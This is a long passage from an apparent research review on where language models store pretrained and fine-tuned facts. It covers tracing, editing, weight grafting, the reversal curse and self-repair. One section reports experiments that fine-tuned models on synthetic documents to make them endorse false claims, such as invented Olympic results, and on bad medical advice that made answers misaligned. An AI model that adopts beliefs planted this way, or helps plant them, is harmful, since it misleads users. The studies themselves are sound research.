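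To compare components, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, define an informative score for each component C:

I_C = R(pretrained model with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(pretrained model)

R is the log-probability of the first token of the correct answer. If grafting one feed-forward layer raises that probability from 1% to 10%, the layer's score is ln 10, or about 2.3. Running this test for every component would take a long time, so researchers estimate the score by multiplying the gradient of R by the weight change. The estimate is exact only for very small changes, and it can miss a component whose effect depends on others changing too.

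Freezing means keeping chosen layers at their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning, so that only the other layers can store the new fact. Feng and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B, freezing either the first 24 or the last 8 of its 32 layers. They also fine-tuned all layers normally, then reset the same groups to their pretrained values. They note that freezing shows where a model can in principle store a fact, while resetting shows where ordinary training did store it. With the first 24 layers frozen, the model still learned its new facts perfectly, but resetting those layers after normal fine-tuning damaged recall. The last eight layers can evidently hold the facts alone, though normal training doesn't store all of them there at full strength.

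A graft or reset can also fail when the weights that hold the fact are still present. In a mixed model, fine-tuned layers receive inputs from pretrained layers that they never worked with in training, and this mismatch may make the answer disappear.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in editing middle feed-forward layers as support for the causal tracing results. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether, for each fact, the layer where tracing locates it is also the best layer to edit.

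They took 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers) completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. They then edited every fact at each of nine layers and measured the result as

rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

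The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together, they explained 94.8%, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested whether edits carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. There, the edit layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Across four editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the share of variation in rewrite scores that could be explained. It also didn't help much for the 74 facts that it located in just a few layers.

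Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit can't show which layer held the original. Hase and colleagues still see causal tracing as a way to answer a different question, namely where the activations carry the information.

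Wang and Veitch extended the argument by searching for the best possible edit at each location. They started from an earlier finding that adding a suitable vector to the outputs of 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads, chosen with a linear probe, makes the model's answers more truthful. This simple edit worked clearly better on the chosen heads than on randomly selected ones, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located there.

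The researchers then trained the edits instead, using a small LoRA update that could act only through the selected heads. Edits at the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but so did edits at 16 random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 matched the full result alone, though none of the 5 had stood out in probing.

A single fact might well have a more definite location than truthfulness, which is a general tendency, but the same standard of evidence applies to both. An edit that works in layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact is stored there unless similar edits fail elsewhere, and researchers have to try seriously to make those other edits work before concluding that they fail.

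However, some layers are better to edit than others. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with using one fixed layer for a whole dataset, in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The fixed layer did nearly as well in most cases. In GPT-2 XL, it scored 99.9% accuracy on one set of questions, against 100% for the individually chosen layers. The gap was larger on a set of biographical texts, 82.6% against 89.0%, but the layer that causal tracing selected scored only 68.9%.

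Researchers can choose a layer to edit without trying them all by computing two gradients, one for the old answer and one for the new, and picking the layer where the two align most strongly. This usually worked better than causal tracing, although the average gain in GPT-2 XL was only about 2%. In LLaMA2-7B, the choice of layer hardly affected edit success on the first set of questions, which averaged 95.8% across three random layers and 96.3% at the selected layer.

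In Datta and colleagues' work, the golden layers, where edits work best, varied between models but were largely the same across datasets. If edits worked best where the original fact was stored, we would expect the best layer to vary much more from fact to fact. A golden layer therefore seems more like a layer where almost any fact is easy to edit than the place where the model stored a particular one. Datta and colleagues interpret golden layers differently, as a sign that knowledge relevant to editing is spread unevenly over the network.

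### Why researchers seldom measure both kinds of fact in the same way

Resetting and grafting require versions of the model from before and after it learned the fact, and both exist for a fine-tuned fact. Researchers can also check that the fact is new. Dai and colleagues tested six base models, which answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of the questions correctly. In their experiments on single facts, they discarded any fact that the base model already got right.

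Even then, the weight delta contains more than the fact, since the model also learns the style and format of the training text. Nief and colleagues control for this by fine-tuning another model on texts of the same form that don't include the tested facts. Anything this model's weights can do must come from learning the task.

To compare a model before and after it learned the capital of France, researchers would need a model trained on all the same pretraining text except whatever reveals that Paris is the capital. No such model exists, so they study pretrained facts mostly by probing, patching and editing, which need only the finished model. Much of the best evidence on fine-tuned facts comes instead from changing parts of the delta, the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. If pretrained facts appear a third of the way up a model in one study and fine-tuned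 facts appear near the top in another, the difference may come from the methods.

Pretraining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can show when a model learned a fact. In the OLMo-7B checkpoints that Hakimi and colleagues examined, accuracy first reached 80% after roughly 100 billion tokens for facts about places, and after roughly 290 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also uses OLMo checkpoints and finds that the model learns many facts early, and that how often a fact occurs in the training text strongly predicts recall.

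Comparing two pretraining checkpoints doesn't isolate the changes made by learning one fact. OLMo's developers saved a checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens at first and less often later, so even neighbouring checkpoints differ by everything the model learned from billions of tokens. There may also be no single moment when a model learns a fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining and tracked their probabilities. Knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates, which gradually faded unless the fact appeared again.

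Inserting invented facts in this way at least gives a pretrained fact a known starting point. With a small model, researchers can control all of the training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) pretrains a small model on a set of known facts until it recalls at least 99% of them, then fine-tunes it on new facts alone until it knows those equally well. Researchers can then apply the same measurements to both kinds of fact, though it isn't clear how far the results carry over to a model trained on trillions of words.

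With large models, researchers can fine-tune checkpoints from different training stages on the same documents. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained one LoRA update on synthetic documents starting from a base model, and another starting from its post-trained version. They then added the update trained on the base model to the post-trained model. They call this grafting, though they transfer the whole update rather than selected parts. For comparison, they also mid-trained one model on the documents and then instruction-tuned it.

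The choice of which model to train affected the results even when the documents were identical. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company unrelated to the documents, a 3% chance of being real. This rose to 53% when Nutter and colleagues trained the post-trained model directly, but only to 18% when they trained the base model and transferred the update to the post-trained one. The transferred update also produced results closer to the mid-trained model's on several tests. The researchers measured answers and used linear probes but didn't compare layers. Others could do that with the same models by resetting or patching layers for a claim introduced at each stage.

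## Two routes by which a model recalls a fine-tuned fact

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model that Keanu Reeves appears in an invented film with Meryl Streep, and the prompt is "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". The model could add the new co-star to the vector at "Reeves", as it mainly does with pretrained facts, or it could recall the co-star only at "with", just before it answers. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) separated the two routes by running a model with fine-tuned weights at some tokens and pretrained weights at the others. Most of the numbers here come from an early version of the paper.

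### Switching weights between tokens

To test enrichment alone, the researchers used fine-tuned weights for every component at the words "Keanu Reeves" and pretrained weights everywhere else. To test recall alone, they used fine-tuned weights only at the word "with".

The model processes one token at a time, and the researchers change its weights between tokens. Later tokens get information from earlier ones through stored vectors, which don't change when the weights do. So even if the model processes "with" using pretrained weights, it still draws on the vectors that the fine-tuned weights computed at "Reeves". If the pretrained weights can produce the right co-star from those vectors, the fact was already available at the subject.

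A layer applies the same weights at every position, so the model may store one copy of the fact and recall it by both routes. A change to one feed-forward layer could matter at "Reeves", at "with", or at both. Grafting by position shows where in the sentence the changed weights are needed, but identifying those weights takes a separate experiment.

The four models were Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers), Gemma 1.1 2B (18), Pythia 2.8B (32) and GPT-2 XL (48). Each of the three datasets covered 1,000 films. The test prompts left out the film's title, so they tested recall of who appeared with whom.

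### Where the fine-tuned weights are needed

All four models recovered nearly all of their fine-tuned accuracy with fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the final token. When the fine-tuned weights were everywhere except those two positions, accuracy was close to zero, about the same as before fine-tuning. The model therefore needs fine-tuned weights in at least one of the two positions to recall the co-star.

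Fine-tuned weights in one place were sometimes enough for a model to find the co-star. With fine-tuned weights only at the final token, Gemma found the co-star for 53% of prompts, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning. With them only at the actor's name, GPT-2 XL did so for 28%. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment. In Gemma, Llama and Pythia, accuracy was near zero when every token except the final one had fine-tuned weights.

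The words between the name and the final token also contributed in some models. Nief and colleagues used pretrained weights for the actor's name and fine-tuned weights for everything else. Llama, Pythia and GPT-2 XL did better this way than with fine-tuned weights at the final token alone, and the difference was large in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. They suspect that these models can also look up the co-star at words such as "starred" or "movie" and then move it to the final token.

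It isn't clear why the models differ. The researchers suggest that attention in the newer models is better at extracting a fact from an unenriched name, and that GPT-2 XL enriches names more because it has more layers. But the four models also differ in their training data, activation functions and normalization, any of which could contribute to the result.

In "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with", the last word, "with", is also part of the relation, so the lookup might depend on that word and not on the final position. The researchers also tried "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Keanu Reeves? A: An actor named", where the last word has nothing to do with films, and got similar results. However, this prompt is very close to one of the training texts, so the result is weak evidence about less familiar wording.

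The three datasets also gave similar results, which surprised the researchers. The pretrained model has a detailed representation of Keanu Reeves but no information about an invented actor, and in the reshuffled films the new facts contradict old ones. The recall route apparently doesn't require a famous subject and may require only a vector that distinguishes one name from another.

### What counts as a correct answer

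For all these percentages, an answer counts as correct if the right token is among the model's five most probable. Nief and colleagues published five randomly chosen examples for Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the final token, the setting that scored 53%.

| Correct token | Its probability | Most probable token | Its probability | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth | 4.0% | Julie | 49.5% | Yes |
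| Uta | 0.8% | John | 90.1% | Yes |
| Jennifer | 70.6% | Jennifer | 70.6% | Yes |
| Marcia | 1.7% | John | 15.2% | No |
| Heather | 3.5% | Ly | 91.6% | Yes |

Four of the five examples count as correct, but the model would usually give the right name in only one of them. Names such as John, Stephen and Elle are among the ten most probable tokens in several examples. The grafted model seems to have learned to name an actor, and it often raises the probability of the right name somewhat without making it the most probable.

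Recall alone brings the right token into the model's top five predictions for 53% of prompts. This is a much more lenient standard than answering correctly, and it allows for the disruption that partial grafting causes.

### Gentler training and real articles

Fine-tuning small models on so many near-identical texts made them forget other things. So the researchers repeated the experiment with a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and 10,000 extra examples from web text and film reviews. The pattern was the same, but each route alone was weaker.

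They also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, plus five rephrasings of each article by a language model. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first name and the final token again restored nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, while using them everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Each route alone recovered less of the accuracy than it had with the templates, so the researchers also reported how often the right token was among the top 50 predictions. Some of these films may have been in Gemma's pretraining data, since press coverage often starts long before a film's release.

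A single route may therefore be strong partly because the model was trained heavily on a few templates. Recall of a fact learned from a handful of ordinary articles probably depends more on both routes together.

### Facts learned in one direction

To find the weights that carry a new fact, the researchers wanted a model that had learned everything in fine-tuning except that fact. They used the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when it has to get from B to A. The curse also affects pretrained facts. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent from the same pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son.

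Fine-tuned models often do much worse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B on facts that included some about invented celebrities. The model saw many of the facts in both directions, but still scored close to 0% on reversed questions about those it had seen in only one. Accuracy on the celebrities rose to 45% when each training text followed a copy of itself with some words hidden, but returned to 0% if the name that answers the reversed question was never hidden. So the model apparently has to be trained to produce a name from the rest of the fact.

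*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order rather than an inability to understand inverse relations. Training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the reversal curse by changing the training data, which raised a 1-billion-parameter model's reversal accuracy from near zero to 50%.

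The test is fair only if the reversed statement follows from the original (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). Co-starring works well here because it is symmetric. If Werner Herzog starred in a film with Nicolas Cage, then Cage starred in it with Herzog.

Nief and colleagues trained one model (the relation model) on sentences in both orders and another (the task model) only on sentences with Herzog first. Both saw the same names and the same kind of text, but only the relation model should be able to complete "Nicolas Cage starred in a movie with". If copying some of the relation model's weights into the task model gives it this ability, those weights must contribute what the task model lacks.

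Evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues suggests that this is more than a new way to reach a fact that the task model already has. They compared feed-forward activations for a fact and its reverse, in models that could answer both, and found them far apart. For models trained with the hidden-word method, a linear probe couldn't tell the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between a fact and an unrelated one. The two directions therefore look like separate entries. This evidence is indirect, however, because these models learned the reversed facts by a different method, and a linear probe would miss a more complicated link between the entries.

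### Which weights carry the new co-star

An attention component uses three sets of matrices to collect information. Queries and keys determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, and values determine what it reads there. The output matrix, O, then converts what all the heads have read into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream:

attention output = O · [Σₜ a₁(t) V₁hₜ ; Σₜ a₂(t) V₂hₜ ; …]

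Here a₁(t) is the share of head 1's attention that goes to token t, hₜ is the (rescaled) vector at that token, and V₁ is the head's value matrix. The semicolons mean the heads' results are stacked into one long vector.

The researchers moved selected matrices from the relation model into the task model at the final token, and they report results for Gemma and Llama, which have a strong recall route. Moving only O and the feed-forward layers worked nearly as well as moving all of attention and the feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model (layers 13–16 of 16 in Llama) were enough for most of the effect. Without O, top-five accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

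As long as both models have learned the same kind of task, learning a new co-star hardly changes which tokens the model attends to or what information it takes from them. It mainly changes how the model uses that information. The researchers think that O learns to trigger the right lookup in the late feed-forward layers, but the experiment doesn't rule out that O also writes part of the answer itself.

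They also tested the two matrices of the feed-forward step separately. The first detects a pattern and the second writes the result, so a new fact might need a change in only one of them. Either matrix combined with O recovered some accuracy, but good recall required both matrices.

A further test combined the pretrained model, a relation model, and a task model trained on similar texts about different actors and films. At the final token, the upper half of the network used the relation model's O and feed-forward layers, and the attention weights otherwise came from the task model. At the actor's name, the test used the pretrained model with some parts replaced by the task model's. None of the weights used at the name had been trained on the tested facts, so the model couldn't have added the co-star there.

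With the task model's attention at the name, Gemma still gave the correct co-star for 63% of prompts and Llama for 34%. Using the task model's feed-forward layers there instead gave about the same result as changing nothing at the name. The fact evidently entered at the final token, but attention at the name helped if it had adapted to this kind of text. This attention may combine the tokens of a multi-token name into a form that the later lookup can use.

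### Comparison with pretrained facts

Much of this matches the standard account of pretrained recall. In both, the subject and the final token are the decisive positions, information passes from the subject to the final token, and the later layers at the final token select the answer. GPT-2 XL, one of the models used to develop the standard account, also showed the strongest enrichment for fine-tuned facts.

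In the standard account, the subject's vector already contains the answer among many other attributes, but Gemma could often raise the right answer into its top five without the answer being in that vector. However, researchers can't graft a pretrained fact in this way, and pretrained facts may also have a strong recall route. For example, the heads in GPT-2 XL whose weights directly link a subject to an answer act at the final token.

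The results of Hochman and colleagues leave the same possibility open. They stopped processing the subject at about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but the final token still went through all the layers. By layer 5, the subject's vector may have contained the answer, or it may only have identified the subject well enough for the model to look up the answer at the final token.

The two kinds of study also seem to disagree about which components matter, but most of the disagreement could come from their methods. Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention harmed the extraction of a pretrained fact more than blocking feed-forward layers did, while recall of the new co-star depended heavily on late feed-forward layers. Blocking a component removes everything it does, including general work such as fetching the subject, whereas grafting between a task model and a relation model leaves the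 general work in place and changes only what the new fact requires. Attention can therefore be necessary for recall and still change little when the model learns one more fact. Blocking attention also removes O's contribution, because O is part of attention.

The tests that isolate enrichment may also underestimate it. A pretrained model that reads "starred in a movie with" may well continue with "her" or "the". Fine-tuned weights at the final token make it predict a co-star's name instead, but predicting a name there is part of the task rather than of any single fact. A fairer test would run the final token on a task model and the name on the relation model. Llama and Pythia might then show more enrichment than they did with pretrained weights at the final token.

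### Moving a fact to another checkpoint

The experiments with films move parts of a weight delta. Nutter and colleagues moved a whole one when they added the update Δ, which a base model had learned from synthetic documents, to the post-trained version:

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The right-hand side is the base model plus two updates, one from training on the documents and one from post-training. Each update was learned without the other present. If post-training had replaced the mechanisms needed to recall the new fact, the combined model should fail to recall it.

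They tested this in Qwen3-14B with five false claims, for example that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Before training, the model endorsed the claims in 9.8% of its answers. This rose to 92.8% when they trained the post-trained model directly, and to 81.8% when they trained the base model and transferred the update to the post-trained one. The transfer left the model's average score on other abilities almost unchanged, at 78.1 compared with 78.9 before, while direct training lowered it to 63.6. The lower endorsement rate after the transfer doesn't explain this difference, because direct training had already lowered the score to 66.3 at an earlier stage, when the model endorsed the claims in 84.2% of its answers.

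The method also worked for invented organizations and AI systems described in the documents. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters), belief that they were real rose from 12.6% to 75.8% with a transferred update and to 73.3% with direct training.

Nutter and colleagues conclude that the new knowledge is "largely orthogonal" to what post-training changes. Here this means that the two updates interfere little with each other. If R is the log-probability of the right answer and both updates are small, then

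R(θ_base + Δ + Δ_post) ≈ R(θ_base) + ∇R·Δ + ∇R·Δ_post

where Δ_post is the change from post-training. Each update makes its own contribution, even if both change the same matrices. A successful transfer therefore shows that the weight delta is separable in its effects, but gives no information about which layers store the fact.

A likely reason for the success is that post-training leaves most of the recall machinery unchanged. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Heads that retrieve answers had almost the same effects in both versions. Early heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt became stronger, with the average effect of the top ten rising from 0.051 to 0.116. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) similarly finds that instruction tuning preserves the circuit that handles conflicts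 between the prompt and the model's knowledge, and mainly adjusts its strength.

Several methods already rely on this separability. *DKL* (2026) proposes training a "knowledge adapter" on the base model and combining it with the instruction-tuned model, which keeps its ability to follow instructions. According to *GIFT* (2026), two methods from 2024, Chat Vector and RE-Adapt, subtract the base model's weights from those of an instruction-tuned model and add the difference to a model that has learned a new language or domain. In both approaches, the result is the base model plus the knowledge update and the instruction-tuning update.

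Not every update transfers this well. Nutter and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B on conversations with bad medical advice, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Direct training made 15.0% of its answers to such questions misaligned, compared with only 0.13% for a transferred update. They had to multiply the transferred update by 3 to reach a similar rate, 15.8%. They saw this mismatch only with data in chat format. Documents that resemble pretraining text seem to change the model in ways that depend less on post-training. It is still unclear whether several such updates, each with its own facts, would work together in one model.

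## One fact in many layers, and what each copy is good for

In the film experiments, using the fine-tuned weights at just the actor's name or just the final token was sometimes enough to recall the new co-star. This suggests that a model can store a fine-tuned fact in more than one place. Pretrained facts also seem to be stored redundantly. But a model can use many components to answer a question without having many copies of the fact. Two copies in different layers may also be useful for different questions.

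### Components that add up to an answer

*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found separate sets of neurons that hold the same fact. The model needed at least one of the sets, and suppressing both together greatly reduced the probability of the answer.

Often, though, the components contribute different things. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied Pythia-2.8B (32 layers) with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component at the final token adds directly to the score of each possible answer. Some attention heads, which they call subject heads, read attributes such as "Italy" and "Rome" from the subject's vector, whatever the question is. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads read the words "country of" and promote many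 countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The feed-forward layers at the final token also promote countries in general.

With invented numbers, the contributions might add up like this:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

"Italy" gets the highest score because it is the only candidate that both sources support. Without the relation heads it would tie with "Rome", and without the subject heads it would tie with "Spain". This isn't redundant storage, since neither source can support recall alone. Chughtai and colleagues exclude identical copies from their definition of an additive mechanism. For each of four relations, they do show two subject heads that each favour the right attribute on their own. But both heads read from the subject's vector, so they may be reading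 the same stored fact.

Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia's feed-forward layers at the final token didn't favour the right country over other countries. By contrast, Nief and colleagues found that when Gemma and Llama recalled a new co-star learned in fine-tuning, they depended heavily on late feed-forward layers at that position. This could be a real difference between pretrained and fine-tuned facts. However, the models differ, and Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct effects of all the feed-forward layers, which could hide a few layers that do favour the right answer.

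### How later layers compensate for a missing one

A common way to look for copies is to remove a component and see whether the model still answers correctly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model (32 layers) and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at the final token with its output for other prompts, then measured what every later layer added to the answer's score:

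change in score = change in the removed layer's own contribution + changes in later layers' contributions

The second term would be zero if the later layers didn't respond, but it was often large and positive. In one example, the researchers removed the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. The late feed-forward layers, which tend to lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the researchers removed middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that adds 1.0 to the score would lower it by only about 0.3. Compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23.

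The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. This model compensated for lost components even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network and that researchers had suspected was the cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour models that can cope with the damage.

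Later work showed that some of the compensation needs no second copy. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and measured the effect on a million tokens of ordinary text. They found compensation in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to normalization. Before a model turns its final vector into scores, it divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the contributions of the remaining components. If the right token has a score of 15, dividing by a number 2% smaller adds about 0.3, even though the other components' outputs haven't changed.

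Neighbouring layers can also make a removed layer look replaceable. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite, 0 unrelated). The next layer also undid more when the previous layer had added more. Removing layer 10 of such a model therefore leaves layer 11 with less to undo, so the net loss is smaller than layer 10's output would suggest.

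This pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, began to appear at 21% and then grew stronger, so the model already has the pattern when fine-tuning adds a new fact. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family on which much of the standard account of factual recall is based.

Removing one component at a time can also miss real backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Earlier research had identified three heads that normally supply "Mary" and eight that take over when those three are missing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a backup head above an ordinary head only 60% of the time, when chance is 50%. Comparing each head before and after removing the three main heads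 raised this to 94%. This task only requires copying a name from the prompt, but a dormant copy of a stored fact would be just as hard to find.

### Three roles in a two-step answer

Feng and colleagues asked which weight changes allow a model to draw a conclusion from a fine-tuned fact, as well as repeat it. They fine-tuned a late pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-7B (32 layers) on facts of the form "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model already knew which language people speak in Tokyo. They then tested it with "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", which it should complete with "Japanese".

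Here the new fact is the first step and a pretrained fact is the second. Another dataset reverses the order. The model learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and must complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple is". It has to use pretrained knowledge to identify the city as Tokyo, then apply the new fact.

Each dataset has 20 invented people and 20 cities, and the model went through the facts eight times. To score an answer, the researchers ranked the 20 possible answers by probability and counted how many came before the right one. A rank of 0 is perfect, and guessing averages 9.5.

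A component is one attention head or one feed-forward layer at a particular token, and three kinds of component play different roles. An informative component stores the new fact. Its score is how much R, the log-probability of the right answer, rises when only that component gets its fine-tuned weights.

An upstream component prepares the input that an informative component needs, such as a vector that identifies John Doe. Fine-tuning doesn't have to change the upstream component. The researchers consider how much R would fall if they replaced this component's output with an average over many prompts, first with fine-tuned weights in the later layers and then with pretrained ones. If R would fall more with the fine-tuned weights, the new fact depends on this component.

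A downstream component processes what the informative component retrieves, for example by getting from "Tokyo" to "Japanese". It keeps its pretrained weights but receives the input it would get if the earlier layers had fine-tuned weights. Its score is how much the resulting output raises R when the rest of the model stays as it was before fine-tuning. The researchers estimated all three scores from gradients.

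For "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the informative components were mainly early and middle feed-forward layers at the tokens of his name, and the downstream components were late feed-forward layers and attention heads at the final token. For the mayor of Tokyo, early and middle feed-forward layers at the landmark's name were upstream, and late feed-forward layers at the final token were informative. In both datasets, some late attention heads at the final token also stored part of the new information.

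This allows a comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned facts inside one model. The layers that supply a landmark's pretrained location are in the same region as those that store John Doe's new home, and the layers that supply a city's pretrained language are in the same region as those that store its new mayor. So in these experiments, which layers matter seems to depend more on what the fact is needed for than on when the model learned it. The comparison is approximate because the informative score measures changes in weights, while the other two measure the effects of activations.

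The two regions also resemble the two routes in the film experiments, enrichment at the name and recall at the final token.

Both parts of a name mattered, whereas the standard account emphasises the last subject token. This doesn't seem unique to fine-tuned facts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) examined how GPT-2 small represents the fact that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. The probability of "basketball" fell furthest when directions for both his first and last names were removed from the first feed-forward layer's weights. This evidence comes from only two athletes.

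### Which copy supports which step

The scores suggest that a new fact can serve as a first step when it is stored in the early and middle layers, and as a second step when it is stored in the late layers. Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing either the first 24 or the last 8 layers during fine-tuning, or by resetting one of those groups after normal fine-tuning. The table gives the mean ranks, where lower is better.

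| Layers with pretrained weights | "John Doe lives in" | Language in his city | "The mayor of Tokyo is" | Mayor of the landmark's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| 1–24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 25–32, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1–24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| 25–32, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
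| 1–32 (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 left direct recall perfect. But the model could no longer correctly answer which language people speak in John Doe's city when the first 24 were frozen, or who the mayor of the city with the temple is when the last 8 were frozen.

The order of the layers explains this. If the link from John Doe to Tokyo is only in the last eight layers, the model retrieves "Tokyo" after it has passed the layers that get from Tokyo to Japanese. The mayor question has the opposite problem. If the link from Tokyo to its new mayor is only in the lower layers, the model can use it when the prompt contains the word "Tokyo". But when the prompt mentions only the temple, the model has to identify the city first, and by then it has passed most of the layers that could supply the mayor.

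Resetting layers shows what ordinary fine-tuning stores in each group. After the researchers reset the last eight layers, the model could still name Tokyo's mayor almost perfectly when asked directly (rank 0.10), but it did poorly when the question described Tokyo by its temple (rank 6.30). A developer who tested only the direct question would wrongly conclude that the remaining copy was as good as the original.

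The two kinds of fact also differed in redundancy. For the mayors, the changes in either group of layers were nearly enough for direct recall on their own, with ranks of 0.95 and 0.10. For the residents, the changes in the first 24 layers were enough, but those in the last eight gave a rank of 5.10, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. This is why Feng and colleagues describe fine-tuned facts as present throughout the model but disproportionately in the early and middle layers. It isn't clear why the late copy was so much weaker for residents, though part of the loss may come from the mismatch between pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper ones.

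In the table, freezing the first 24 layers improved the answers about the landmark's mayor, from 1.80 to 0.50. Probably the last eight layers had to learn the whole fact when they trained alone, whereas in ordinary training the lower layers had already reduced most of the error. Gradient descent changes all layers at once and makes little further change once their combined output is right. It can therefore spread a fact over many layers without making any one copy strong enough to work alone.

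These results locate facts only roughly, because the first group is three quarters of the model, so "early" includes layers well past the middle. With 20 possible answers, a rank of 0 only means that the right one ranked above the other 19, and the model might still give some other word a higher probability. The results still qualify what Hase and colleagues found about model editing. An edit may work in almost any layer if the test is a direct question, but the layer can determine what the model can infer from the edit. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should edit a fact throughout the model.

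### How pretraining could build the machinery that reads new facts

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" stores the fact in a form that the layers responsible for languages can use, even though the training doesn't involve languages. Feng and colleagues think pretraining makes this possible. Suppose the model has already learned where somebody lives and then trains on a sentence about the language people speak in that person's city. It can reduce its error by memorizing the sentence, or by building a connection that retrieves the city and looks up the language. That connection would then work for facts the model learns later.

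If this is right, the order of the training data should matter. A model trained on the second sentence before it has learned where the person lives has no city to retrieve, so it can only memorize the sentence. The researchers tested this with two invented verbs. They paired each of 20 cities with a random animal, for example Tokyo with the tiger, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They then trained OLMo-7B on such sentences about 80 people. They put all the "dax" facts first for one model, put all the "wug" implications first for another, and mixed the two for a third. Each model's training data included every sentence eight times.

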